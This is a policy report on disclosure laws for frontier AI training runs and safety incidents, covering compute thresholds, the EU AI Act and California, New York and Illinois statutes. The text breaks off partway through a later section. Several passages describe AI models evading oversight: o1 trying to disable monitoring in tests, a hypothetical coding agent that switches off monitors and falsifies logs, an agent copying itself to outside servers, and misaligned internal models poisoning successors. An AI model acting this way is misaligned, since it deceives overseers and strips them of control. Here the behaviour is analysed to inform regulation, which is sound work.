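# Mandatory Disclosure of Frontier AI Training Runs and Safety Incidents: The Rules, Compliance and Evasion

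## What developers know that outsiders do not

Mandatory disclosure laws for frontier AI require the developers of the most capable AI models to publish documents about those models, notify an authority of large training runs, or report safety incidents. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are two examples. These laws cover few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The rules exist because developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer knows how it built a model, how the model behaved in tests and what went wrong along the way. A regulator, customer or academic learns most of this only if the developer chooses to tell them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, concluded that frontier developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks.

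### Training runs and training compute

A frontier AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In a training run, computers pass a large amount of data through the model and gradually adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. For a language model, the data is mostly text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the compute for the whole run.

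The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's statute applies to models trained with more than 10^26. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter because developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before the run starts, and because using more of it generally produces a more capable model. But they also call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They think it should be used to identify models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs.

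### One estimate, worked through

There is a rule of thumb for estimating the compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations, as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The computers then work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token.

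Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly five times the European threshold and a little under half the Californian threshold of 10^26, which the same model would reach at about 42 trillion tokens.

A developer can check the result against its hardware records using the second method in the guidelines, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In a worked example, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia H100 chips. At half that speed, the invented run would occupy 20,000 H100s for about eight weeks.

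The developer has all these inputs in its logs, but an outsider often has none of them. *Data-Centric AI Governance (2024)* observed that the makers of most well-known commercial models did not publish their compute, and that the circulating figures for proprietary models were third-party estimates. Errors in the inputs to such estimates multiply. If an outsider can guess the invented model's parameter count and token count only to within a factor of two each, the compute estimate ranges from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26. The outsider can be fairly sure that the model passes the European threshold but can't tell whether it passes the Californian one.

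Even the developer's own figure leaves some room for judgement. The European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, if the developer documents its assumptions. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, when it had used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it, and still be within that margin.

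A reported compute total also depends on what the developer has to count. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates its own private training data must include the compute for all of it, even for samples it throws away. It need not include compute for safety tests, or for training a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one (distillation). Heim and Koessler favored counting only the main run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, but California and the EU count fine-tuning too. To check a reported total, an outsider would therefore need to know a good deal about how the company works, beyond the size of the model.

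### Incidents and near misses

There is not yet an agreed definition of an AI safety incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines one broadly, as an event that caused harm or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. The paper distinguishes both from a hazard, a dangerous condition that has not yet led to any event.

A model that can write working attack code against hospital computers is a hazard. If an AI agent sends that code to a real hospital during a test and a firewall stops it, that is a near miss. If the hospital's systems go down, that is a harm event. The statutes mostly use narrower terms, such as California's "critical safety incident", which exclude many near misses.

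Near misses are also the events that outsiders are least likely to hear about. Harm usually has a victim who can complain, sue or call a journalist, while a near miss inside a company's test environment may leave only a log file. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the voluntary AI Incident Database did not track near misses or vulnerabilities. It then held more than 2,000 reports, which concerned tangible harms from AI systems already in use.

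### What only the developer can observe

Kolt and colleagues listed information that developers could report. The list includes details of current and upcoming training runs, the results of internal and external safety tests, near misses, and cases in which a company's safety procedures failed or its staff did not follow them.

| | What the developer has | What an outsider can find out unaided |
|---|---|---|
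| Training compute | Parameter and token counts, records of chip use | A rough estimate, often from guessed inputs |
| Test results | Every result, including those it never published | The outcome of tests on the released version |
| Unreleased models | Their existence, their abilities and how staff use them | Very little, short of a leak |
| Failures during testing | Logs, and any internal investigation | Nothing, unless someone outside notices the effects |

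Outsiders depend largely on developers to publish their test results. Bommasani and colleagues quote the system card (a long public document on a model and its testing) that OpenAI issued for its model o1. In one test, the model had reason to believe that its actions were monitored and that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. If OpenAI had left this result out, someone with access to the released model might have found something similar, but they could not have learned what OpenAI knew before the release.

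The same study compares AI with tobacco and oil. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Independent research is harder in the case of AI, because scientists could study smokers and the atmosphere without those industries' permission but can't study a model that has never left its developer's servers.

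Developers' information advantage shrinks after release. Wei and Heim point out that knowledge of harm is then likely to be spread among many parties. With pesticides, for example, poison control centres, doctors and farm workers each know about some of the harm. A developer may well be the last to hear that a customer has misused its model. The case for making developers report is therefore strongest for what happens before release and inside the company.

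### Publishing, filing and staying silent

Public disclosure makes information available for anyone to read, on a company's website or in an official register. In confidential reporting, a company files information with an authority, and the public may not read it. The EU's regulator, for example, takes filings through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe as protecting the filings' confidentiality.

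A public document lets any competent reader look for mistakes, but it also reaches competitors and attackers, so companies have a reason to leave out detail. A confidential filing can include more, but everyone else has to rely on the authority to read it and act on it. Kolt and colleagues would have developers share details of training and development only with government, and share information on risks and safeguards with government, independent experts and other developers that contribute their own reports.

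When a company discloses nothing, there are at least three possible explanations. Suppose the developer of the invented model plans a bigger successor. It might stop the training run at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay below California's threshold. This is avoidance, which means lawfully arranging its conduct so that the duty to disclose does not apply. It might instead train to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, release the model, and publish none of the required documents or publish false ones. This is evasion, which is illegal. Or it might have a near miss that no statute covers, in which case it has no duty to disclose. In each case, an outsider may see only that a document is missing. Telling the cases apart requires the text of the law and, usually, facts that only the developer has.

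### From model cards to statutes

Disclosure began as a voluntary practice, with researchers devising the model card, a short standard document on a model's intended uses and test results. Kolt and colleagues note that by 2024 the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini were publishing some information of this kind. In 2023 several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government of planned or ongoing work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the order has since been rescinded. China's rules of August 2023 required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government, but they addressed content more than catastrophic risk. Voluntary promises had a mixed record. Four developers agreed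 at the UK's Bletchley summit in 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* relays a Politico report of April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. The following month, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had made new commitments, including to publish a safety framework. Binding law on frontier models followed in 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and on 29 September California's governor signed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. The legislature acted because, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers already published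 safety frameworks voluntarily but not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

### Five questions for any disclosure regime

Disclosure regimes differ in many details, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each. The Seoul commitments are a convenient first case because they are short. The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

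1. Who must report? At Seoul, only the companies that signed. A statute has to draw the line itself, usually by compute, revenue or both.
2. What must they report? A safety framework setting out, among other things, the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The signatories made no promise to report individual training runs or incidents.
3. When? By the next summit, in France, with public updates if a company's approach changed.
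4. To whom? To the public, with more detailed information going to "trusted actors" such as the company's home government.
5. Who may read it? Anyone may read the public part. But a company could hold back whatever would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

The last two questions are easy to confuse. An agency that receives a report may publish it, share it with other agencies or keep it confidential, with very different results for everyone outside the agency.

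Wei and Heim use a list of seven features for incident reporting. One of them, the system's purpose, underlies all five questions. A system may be meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes or to hold companies to account. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both, since a company that expects a fine has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing report.

### The evidence and its limits

To judge whether disclosure rules work, one must first read the statutes and official guidance to learn what a company must do. These don't show whether any company complies. Economic theory can explain when a company would volunteer bad news and when it would keep quiet, but the answer depends on assumptions about costs and about what outsiders already suspect.

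Older disclosure laws have years of measured results, which AI does not yet have. Researchers can compare pollution or medical errors before and after a reporting duty took effect, and can sometimes isolate the effect of the duty. Factories and hospitals are different from AI developers, though, and Bommasani and colleagues, who rely heavily on historical comparison, warn that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel.

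Evidence on AI companies themselves is more direct but patchier. An audit of published documents can count what a company included and compare it with the requirements or with its rivals' documents. It will rarely detect a bad test result that the company omitted. For the incidents of 2026, we can compare what happened with what companies disclosed and when, but only for events that eventually came to light. Enforcement cases show which failures an authority was willing to contest, but the record is very short. The European Commission gained its power to fine the developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so the absence of fines before that date does not show whether developers complied.

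## What the law requires about training runs and models

No regime now in force requires developers to tell the public that a training run is under way. The European Commission may learn of a run before it starts, and for a little over a year a US executive order provided for the federal government to learn of runs too. The public usually first learns about a model from documents published with its release.

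### The American notice rule, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to requiring companies to report training runs themselves. Section 4.2 required them to report planned and ongoing work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as who held a model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model performed in adversarial safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were provisional, pending a definition from the Commerce Department.

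These reports went to the government, and the order gave the public no right to read them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and extended them to training planned for the next six months, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to notify the government.

### The European Union

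The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, also uses a compute threshold. It considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*.

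Every such provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

The notice is the closest thing in current law to announcing a training run. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must give notice within two weeks of its model having high-impact capabilities, or of when "it becomes known" that the model will have them. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

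The second trigger can bring the deadline forward considerably. The invented model from earlier, which took 4.8 × 10^25 operations over about eight weeks, would pass 10^25 on the twelfth day. If the two-week notice period started only then, the Commission might not hear about the run until day 26, when it was almost half finished. But a company that has booked 20,000 chips for eight weeks knows roughly what the total will be, so its two weeks start earlier, possibly before the run does. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* likewise says that notice is due before training if the provider can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

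A provider may contest the classification. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It defines "systemic risk" separately, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must pose this risk as well as have those capabilities. The provider can therefore send evidence with its notice that its model, despite its capabilities, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the classification stands.

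The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. Only one of these criteria concerns compute. A provider must wait six months after a designation before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one. Its page on the article, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, links to guidelines but not to a list, and the article sets no deadline for publication. Without a list, outsiders can't check whether the Commission classifies a company's latest model as having systemic risk. They also can't distinguish a provider that never gave notice from one that gave notice and persuaded the Commission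 not to classify its model that way.

Providers must publish the summary of training content. In July 2025 the Commission issued a template whose fields include the web domains a provider crawled and the names of its crawlers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, counted 39 summaries in early August 2026. Later that month the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's FAQ.

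Providers record compute figures in the technical documentation instead. Most leading providers have signed the Code of Practice, which offers one voluntary way to comply with the Act. It includes a standard form covering compute, energy use, datasets and technical specifications. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories keep this documentation for at least ten years and show it on request to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model. The Act does not require them to publish it, so the public can't see the compute figure that largely decides a model's legal status.

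### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that the run has started.

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with the reasons for the change. A company's first framework might be a sign that it has begun training its first frontier model, but this is weak evidence because the major developers published frameworks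 before any law required them to.

The second document is the transparency report, due before or at the moment of deployment. Every frontier developer has to include seven basic items:

- its website
- a way to contact it
- the release date
- supported languages
- types of output
- intended uses
- general restrictions on use

A large frontier developer must also include in its report summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of third-party evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all the required information is enough. The statute does not require the report to give the training compute, the model's size or the dates of the training run, so readers can't use it to check the developer's compute calculations.

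Two definitions narrow the duty further. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer need not report its tests for lesser harms. "Deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company could share a model with outside testers for months before the report was due.

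The statute's civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with less revenue must publish the seven basic items, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

Since January 2026, California's other disclosure law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about their training data. They must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and has no compute or revenue threshold.

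*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what AB 2013 requires developers to disclose about their training data: the datasets' size and sources, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they include personal or copyrighted material, how the developer processed them, and any use of synthetic data. The law requires only high-level summaries of this information.

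Outsiders can rarely verify these summaries. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so a book that never appears in its outputs may still have been in its training data. Some techniques test whether a developer trained on a particular document, but the tester needs to know which document to try. Shen and colleagues point out that questioning a model can't reveal whether the people in its data consented.

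### New York, South Korea and China

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers must register with the state from November 2026. This addresses a gap in California's rules, which have no register and leave each company to decide whether it is covered. But New York's register lists companies, so a new entry would not show that a training run had begun.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a compute threshold, which a government decree sets at 10^26 operations. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The article does not require notice before training or publication of what companies submit.

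China has a public register, but it covers services rather than models. Article 17 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers to complete a security assessment and a filing if their services could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. The requirement does not depend on compute. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing, with each service's name, company and filing date. Anyone can look up whether a Chinese chatbot has gone through the process, which nobody can do for a systemic-risk model in the EU. A model that a Chinese company is still training, or uses only internally, would not appear on the lists.

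### Models that stay inside the company

Developers increasingly use their best models, some of them months from release, to write code, run experiments and train the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its staff used the Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. Charnock and colleagues worry that a misaligned model used this way could manipulate safety research or poison the training data of its successors.

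California has the most explicit rule. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, and developers submit them through a secure portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

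The word "any" gives developers some discretion, because the statute requires a summary of the assessments a company makes, and the company's own framework largely determines which assessments it makes. A developer with a thorough framework will have more to file than one with a vague framework.

European law is less clear about models kept in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that meant to keep a model in-house could therefore argue that the Act doesn't apply and that it owed no notice, however much compute it used. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the opposite reading. It exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary models but adds that models with systemic risk should always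 be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, so the question looks open.

The Code of Practice requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, describing among other things how they have used it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, and by then they may have been using it internally for months.

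Charnock and colleagues object that neither California nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployment, or what they should make public. They propose a much more concrete list, including how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tested if a model can fool its monitors. They concede that revealing some of this could help rivals, who might learn of a new training run well before release, or speed up their own work on seeing compute shift to internal use. They therefore suggest that developers publish summaries and give the detail to regulators and trusted third parties. They count New York's act among the laws that require private periodic reports, so the same list could be used there.

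### What compute thresholds miss

Compute thresholds give developers a fairly clear test, but they exclude some models as capable as those they cover.

California and the EU both count reinforcement learning toward their compute thresholds. In this later stage of training, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A developer therefore can't avoid either threshold by moving compute from the main run to this stage, but a model can cross a threshold after release. For example, a company might release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold of 10^26, and publish no transparency report. Over the next six months it adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. The upgraded model is a frontier model, so the company must publish a report when it deploys it, but customers will already have used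 a very similar model for six months without one.

If the company had planned the upgrade all along, it was a frontier developer from the start, because California's definition includes compute that a developer "intends to use". Proving that intent would require the company's internal plans.

Both thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. A model often does better if it can work on a question for longer, and Charnock and colleagues note that this can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute suggests.

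Distillation leaves a wider gap. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its outputs to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The EU doesn't count the parent's training, so the small model falls below the threshold there even if it nearly matches the parent on some tasks. SB 53 has no clause on distillation. It counts the compute used in the original run and in later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a model trained from scratch on the parent's outputs is arguably not a changed version of the parent. A company that trained both models is at least a frontier developer because of the parent, but a rival that trained the small model on the parent's publicly available outputs may have no duties under SB 53.

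It can be unclear who is responsible for a modified model. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that the Commission has given only indicative criteria for when a modification produces a new model. Under the main criterion, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented model, that threshold is 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Few customers would use nearly that much, but fine-tuning with far less compute can remove a model's safety training.

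Two clauses in California's law seem to conflict when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. A start-up might download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with 10^22. The definition of a frontier model counts the original run, which suggests that the start-up now has one. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used", and the start-up used very little. The second clause probably exempts the start-up, but no court has ruled on the question.

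Progress in training methods also makes fixed compute thresholds less reliable, because better models don't always take more compute to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. If that is right, a threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model.

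The EU has more ways to correct for this than California does. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model that falls below it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating ESM3, a model for designing proteins. Its developer trained it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, but according to the paper it has other qualifying properties under the Act, including its unusual kinds of input and output. Biden's order would have covered ESM3 automatically because it set a separate threshold for biological models.

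In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. A compute threshold makes coverage easy for developers to predict but hard for outsiders to verify.

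### Whether firms stay below the line on purpose

There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model below a legal threshold, but this is only weak evidence that none has. Doing so would be legal, so a company would have no violation to admit, and it could truthfully cite other reasons for a smaller run, such as the lower cost of serving the model. Outside estimates of compute are also too rough to show a cluster of models just under 10^25 or 10^26, which would suggest avoidance.

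Companies probably have more reason to keep a model under the compute threshold in Europe, where the threshold determines the duties for each model separately. In California, a company that has already trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer whatever it does next, so keeping its next model under 10^26 operations would mainly spare it a transparency report.

Authorities may be no better placed to detect it. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They complained that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

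| Regime | Who must disclose | What | When | To whom | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | Ongoing and planned training, security of weights, safety tests | Before and during training | Federal government | Nothing |
| EU: notice | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that it will | Commission | A list of models, apparently not yet published |
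| EU: training content | Providers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content | When the model reaches the market | Public | The summary |
| EU: technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk | Compute, energy, data, design | Kept up to date, shown on request | AI Office; in part, companies building on the model | Nothing, unless the provider volunteers it |
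| SB 53: framework | Large frontier developers | How they assess and manage catastrophic risk | Reviewed yearly; material changes within 30 days | Public | The framework, with any redactions |
| SB 53: transparency report | Frontier developers, with more from large ones | Basic facts; risk assessments from large developers | At or before deployment | Public | The report, with any redactions |
| SB 53: internal use | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
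| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians | Summary of training data | Before release or substantial modification | Public | The summary |
| New York RAISE Act: registration | Frontier developers the act covers | Registration of the company | From November 2026 | State | At most, which companies have registered |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies with systems at or above 10^26 | Results of risk management | After carrying it out | Minister of Science and ICT | Nothing under Article 32 |
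| China's interim measures | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Around launch | Cyberspace Administration | A list of filed services |

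## What the law requires when something goes wrong

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three laws define the term identically. Europe's separate reporting duty covers more kinds of harm and requires much longer reports.

### Four kinds of incident

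Under the three state laws, each of these is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

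Only the last of these can happen without anyone coming to harm.

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's best model, none of the three laws requires the company to report the theft. If the thieves later use the model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, and the company must report it once it learns of the connection.

The bar for catastrophic harm is much higher. As in developers' risk assessments, it means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The category covers harm from a model that helps with weapons, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack by an AI agent that destroyed $900 million of property and injured nobody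 would probably not count. The wording leaves room for argument because it sets no minimum for the harm itself, but it would be odd to say that a risk of 50 deaths had materialized when one person was injured.

Developers must report a loss of control if it injures even one person, but none of the laws defines "loss of control." If an AI agent copied itself to outside servers and ran there for a week without anyone getting hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this category.

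Arnold and Llerena object that a government will usually hear about mass casualties even without a reporting law, but lacks information about the events that come before them.

### The deception category

The deception category is the only one that can cover a near miss, and it has six elements. In a hypothetical case, a developer uses an AI agent to write code. Monitoring software keeps interrupting the agent's work, so the agent switches it off and writes false log entries to make everything look normal.

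- It must be a frontier model. If the agent runs on a smaller model, trained with less than 10^26 operations, the developer has no duty to report.
- The model must use deceptive techniques. False log entries are a fairly clear example. If the agent had switched off the monitor and made no attempt to hide it, the case would be much weaker.
- It must use them against its own developer. Deceiving a customer to get around the customer's controls doesn't count.
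- Its purpose must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, as it was here.
- It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior. The agent was doing ordinary work, so this element is met. The attempts by OpenAI's o1 to disable its monitoring would fail here, because they occurred in a test that an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, designed to look for such behavior.
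- The manner of the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena expect the last element to be the hardest to satisfy. The laws don't define the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. The developer could argue that the agent was only trying to finish a job and came nowhere near endangering 50 people. An employee could answer that a model that falsifies logs over a coding task might do the same when the stakes are much higher. Both positions seem reasonable, and the developer makes the first decision.

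A company may also need a long investigation to find out whether its model deceived it. Arnold and Llerena think this investigation shouldn't have to come before the report, since incident reports are supposed to produce that information. They found it unclear whether the definition covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### When the clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. New York allows 72 hours. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) starts that period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief, and requires developers to report to the state's emergency management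 agency and its attorney general.

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose an engineer finds the agent's false log entries on day 1. By day 3 the company has enough evidence to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and on day 24 an internal investigation confirms it. New York and Illinois would require a report by day 6. If "discovering" an incident in California means confirming it, the California report would be due on day 39. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reads California's law this way, as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. It also shows that New York's wording was deliberate, because Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's terms and legislators held out for the shorter deadline and the earlier trigger.

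Even so, the belief that starts the reporting period must be that a *critical safety incident* has occurred. A company that is sure its model deceived it, but doubts that this shows any increase in catastrophic risk, could decide in good faith that the period never started.

All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In California, the developer must still file its report with Cal OES within 15 days. But unless deception is involved, an event only meets the definition of a critical safety incident if someone has already been harmed, so the emergency rule does more to prevent further injuries than the first one. If the intelligence service in the earlier example threatened a hospital with the stolen model,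 the developer would have no duty under this rule to warn anyone.

California's duty has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed its act on 6 July 2026, and according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it takes effect on the same day as New York's. California's deadline, the longest of the three, is therefore the only one in force during 2026.

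### What a report must contain

A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The agencies' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A lawful report on the coding agent could be four or five sentences long.

The state laws don't require the developer to explain what caused the incident, how long it took to notice, whether anything similar had happened before, or what it has done to prevent a repeat. Arnold and Llerena would want reports to cover all of this, as well as the model's instructions and the restrictions it escaped. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

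The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the channels developers use, including the portal run by Cal OES. Each state's agency must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Public reporting could help when a victim or an outside researcher notices something the developer has missed, though an outsider would struggle to show that a model had deceived its own developer.

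### Penalties

California's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies to failing to report an incident. New York and Illinois set the same maximum for a first violation but raise it to $3 million for later ones. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but these penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid a critical safety incident would break the law in all three states but owe no civil penalty for it.

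For the companies that do face penalties, the amounts are small. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could count as a large frontier developer, which would have just over $500 million. The laws don't specify whether each further day without a report is a new violation, but New York and Illinois do set a penalty of $1,000 a day for large developers that fail to file the separate statement identifying the company and its owners.

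Federal incident reports could eventually replace the state ones. All three laws let the state designate federal rules or guidance on incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer could then comply with the state law by following the federal rules or guidance. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also required independent audits.

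### How California narrowed its bill

The summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required more, but amendments on 5 September cut it back. Legislative staff listed 13 changes in two analyses, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) and the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

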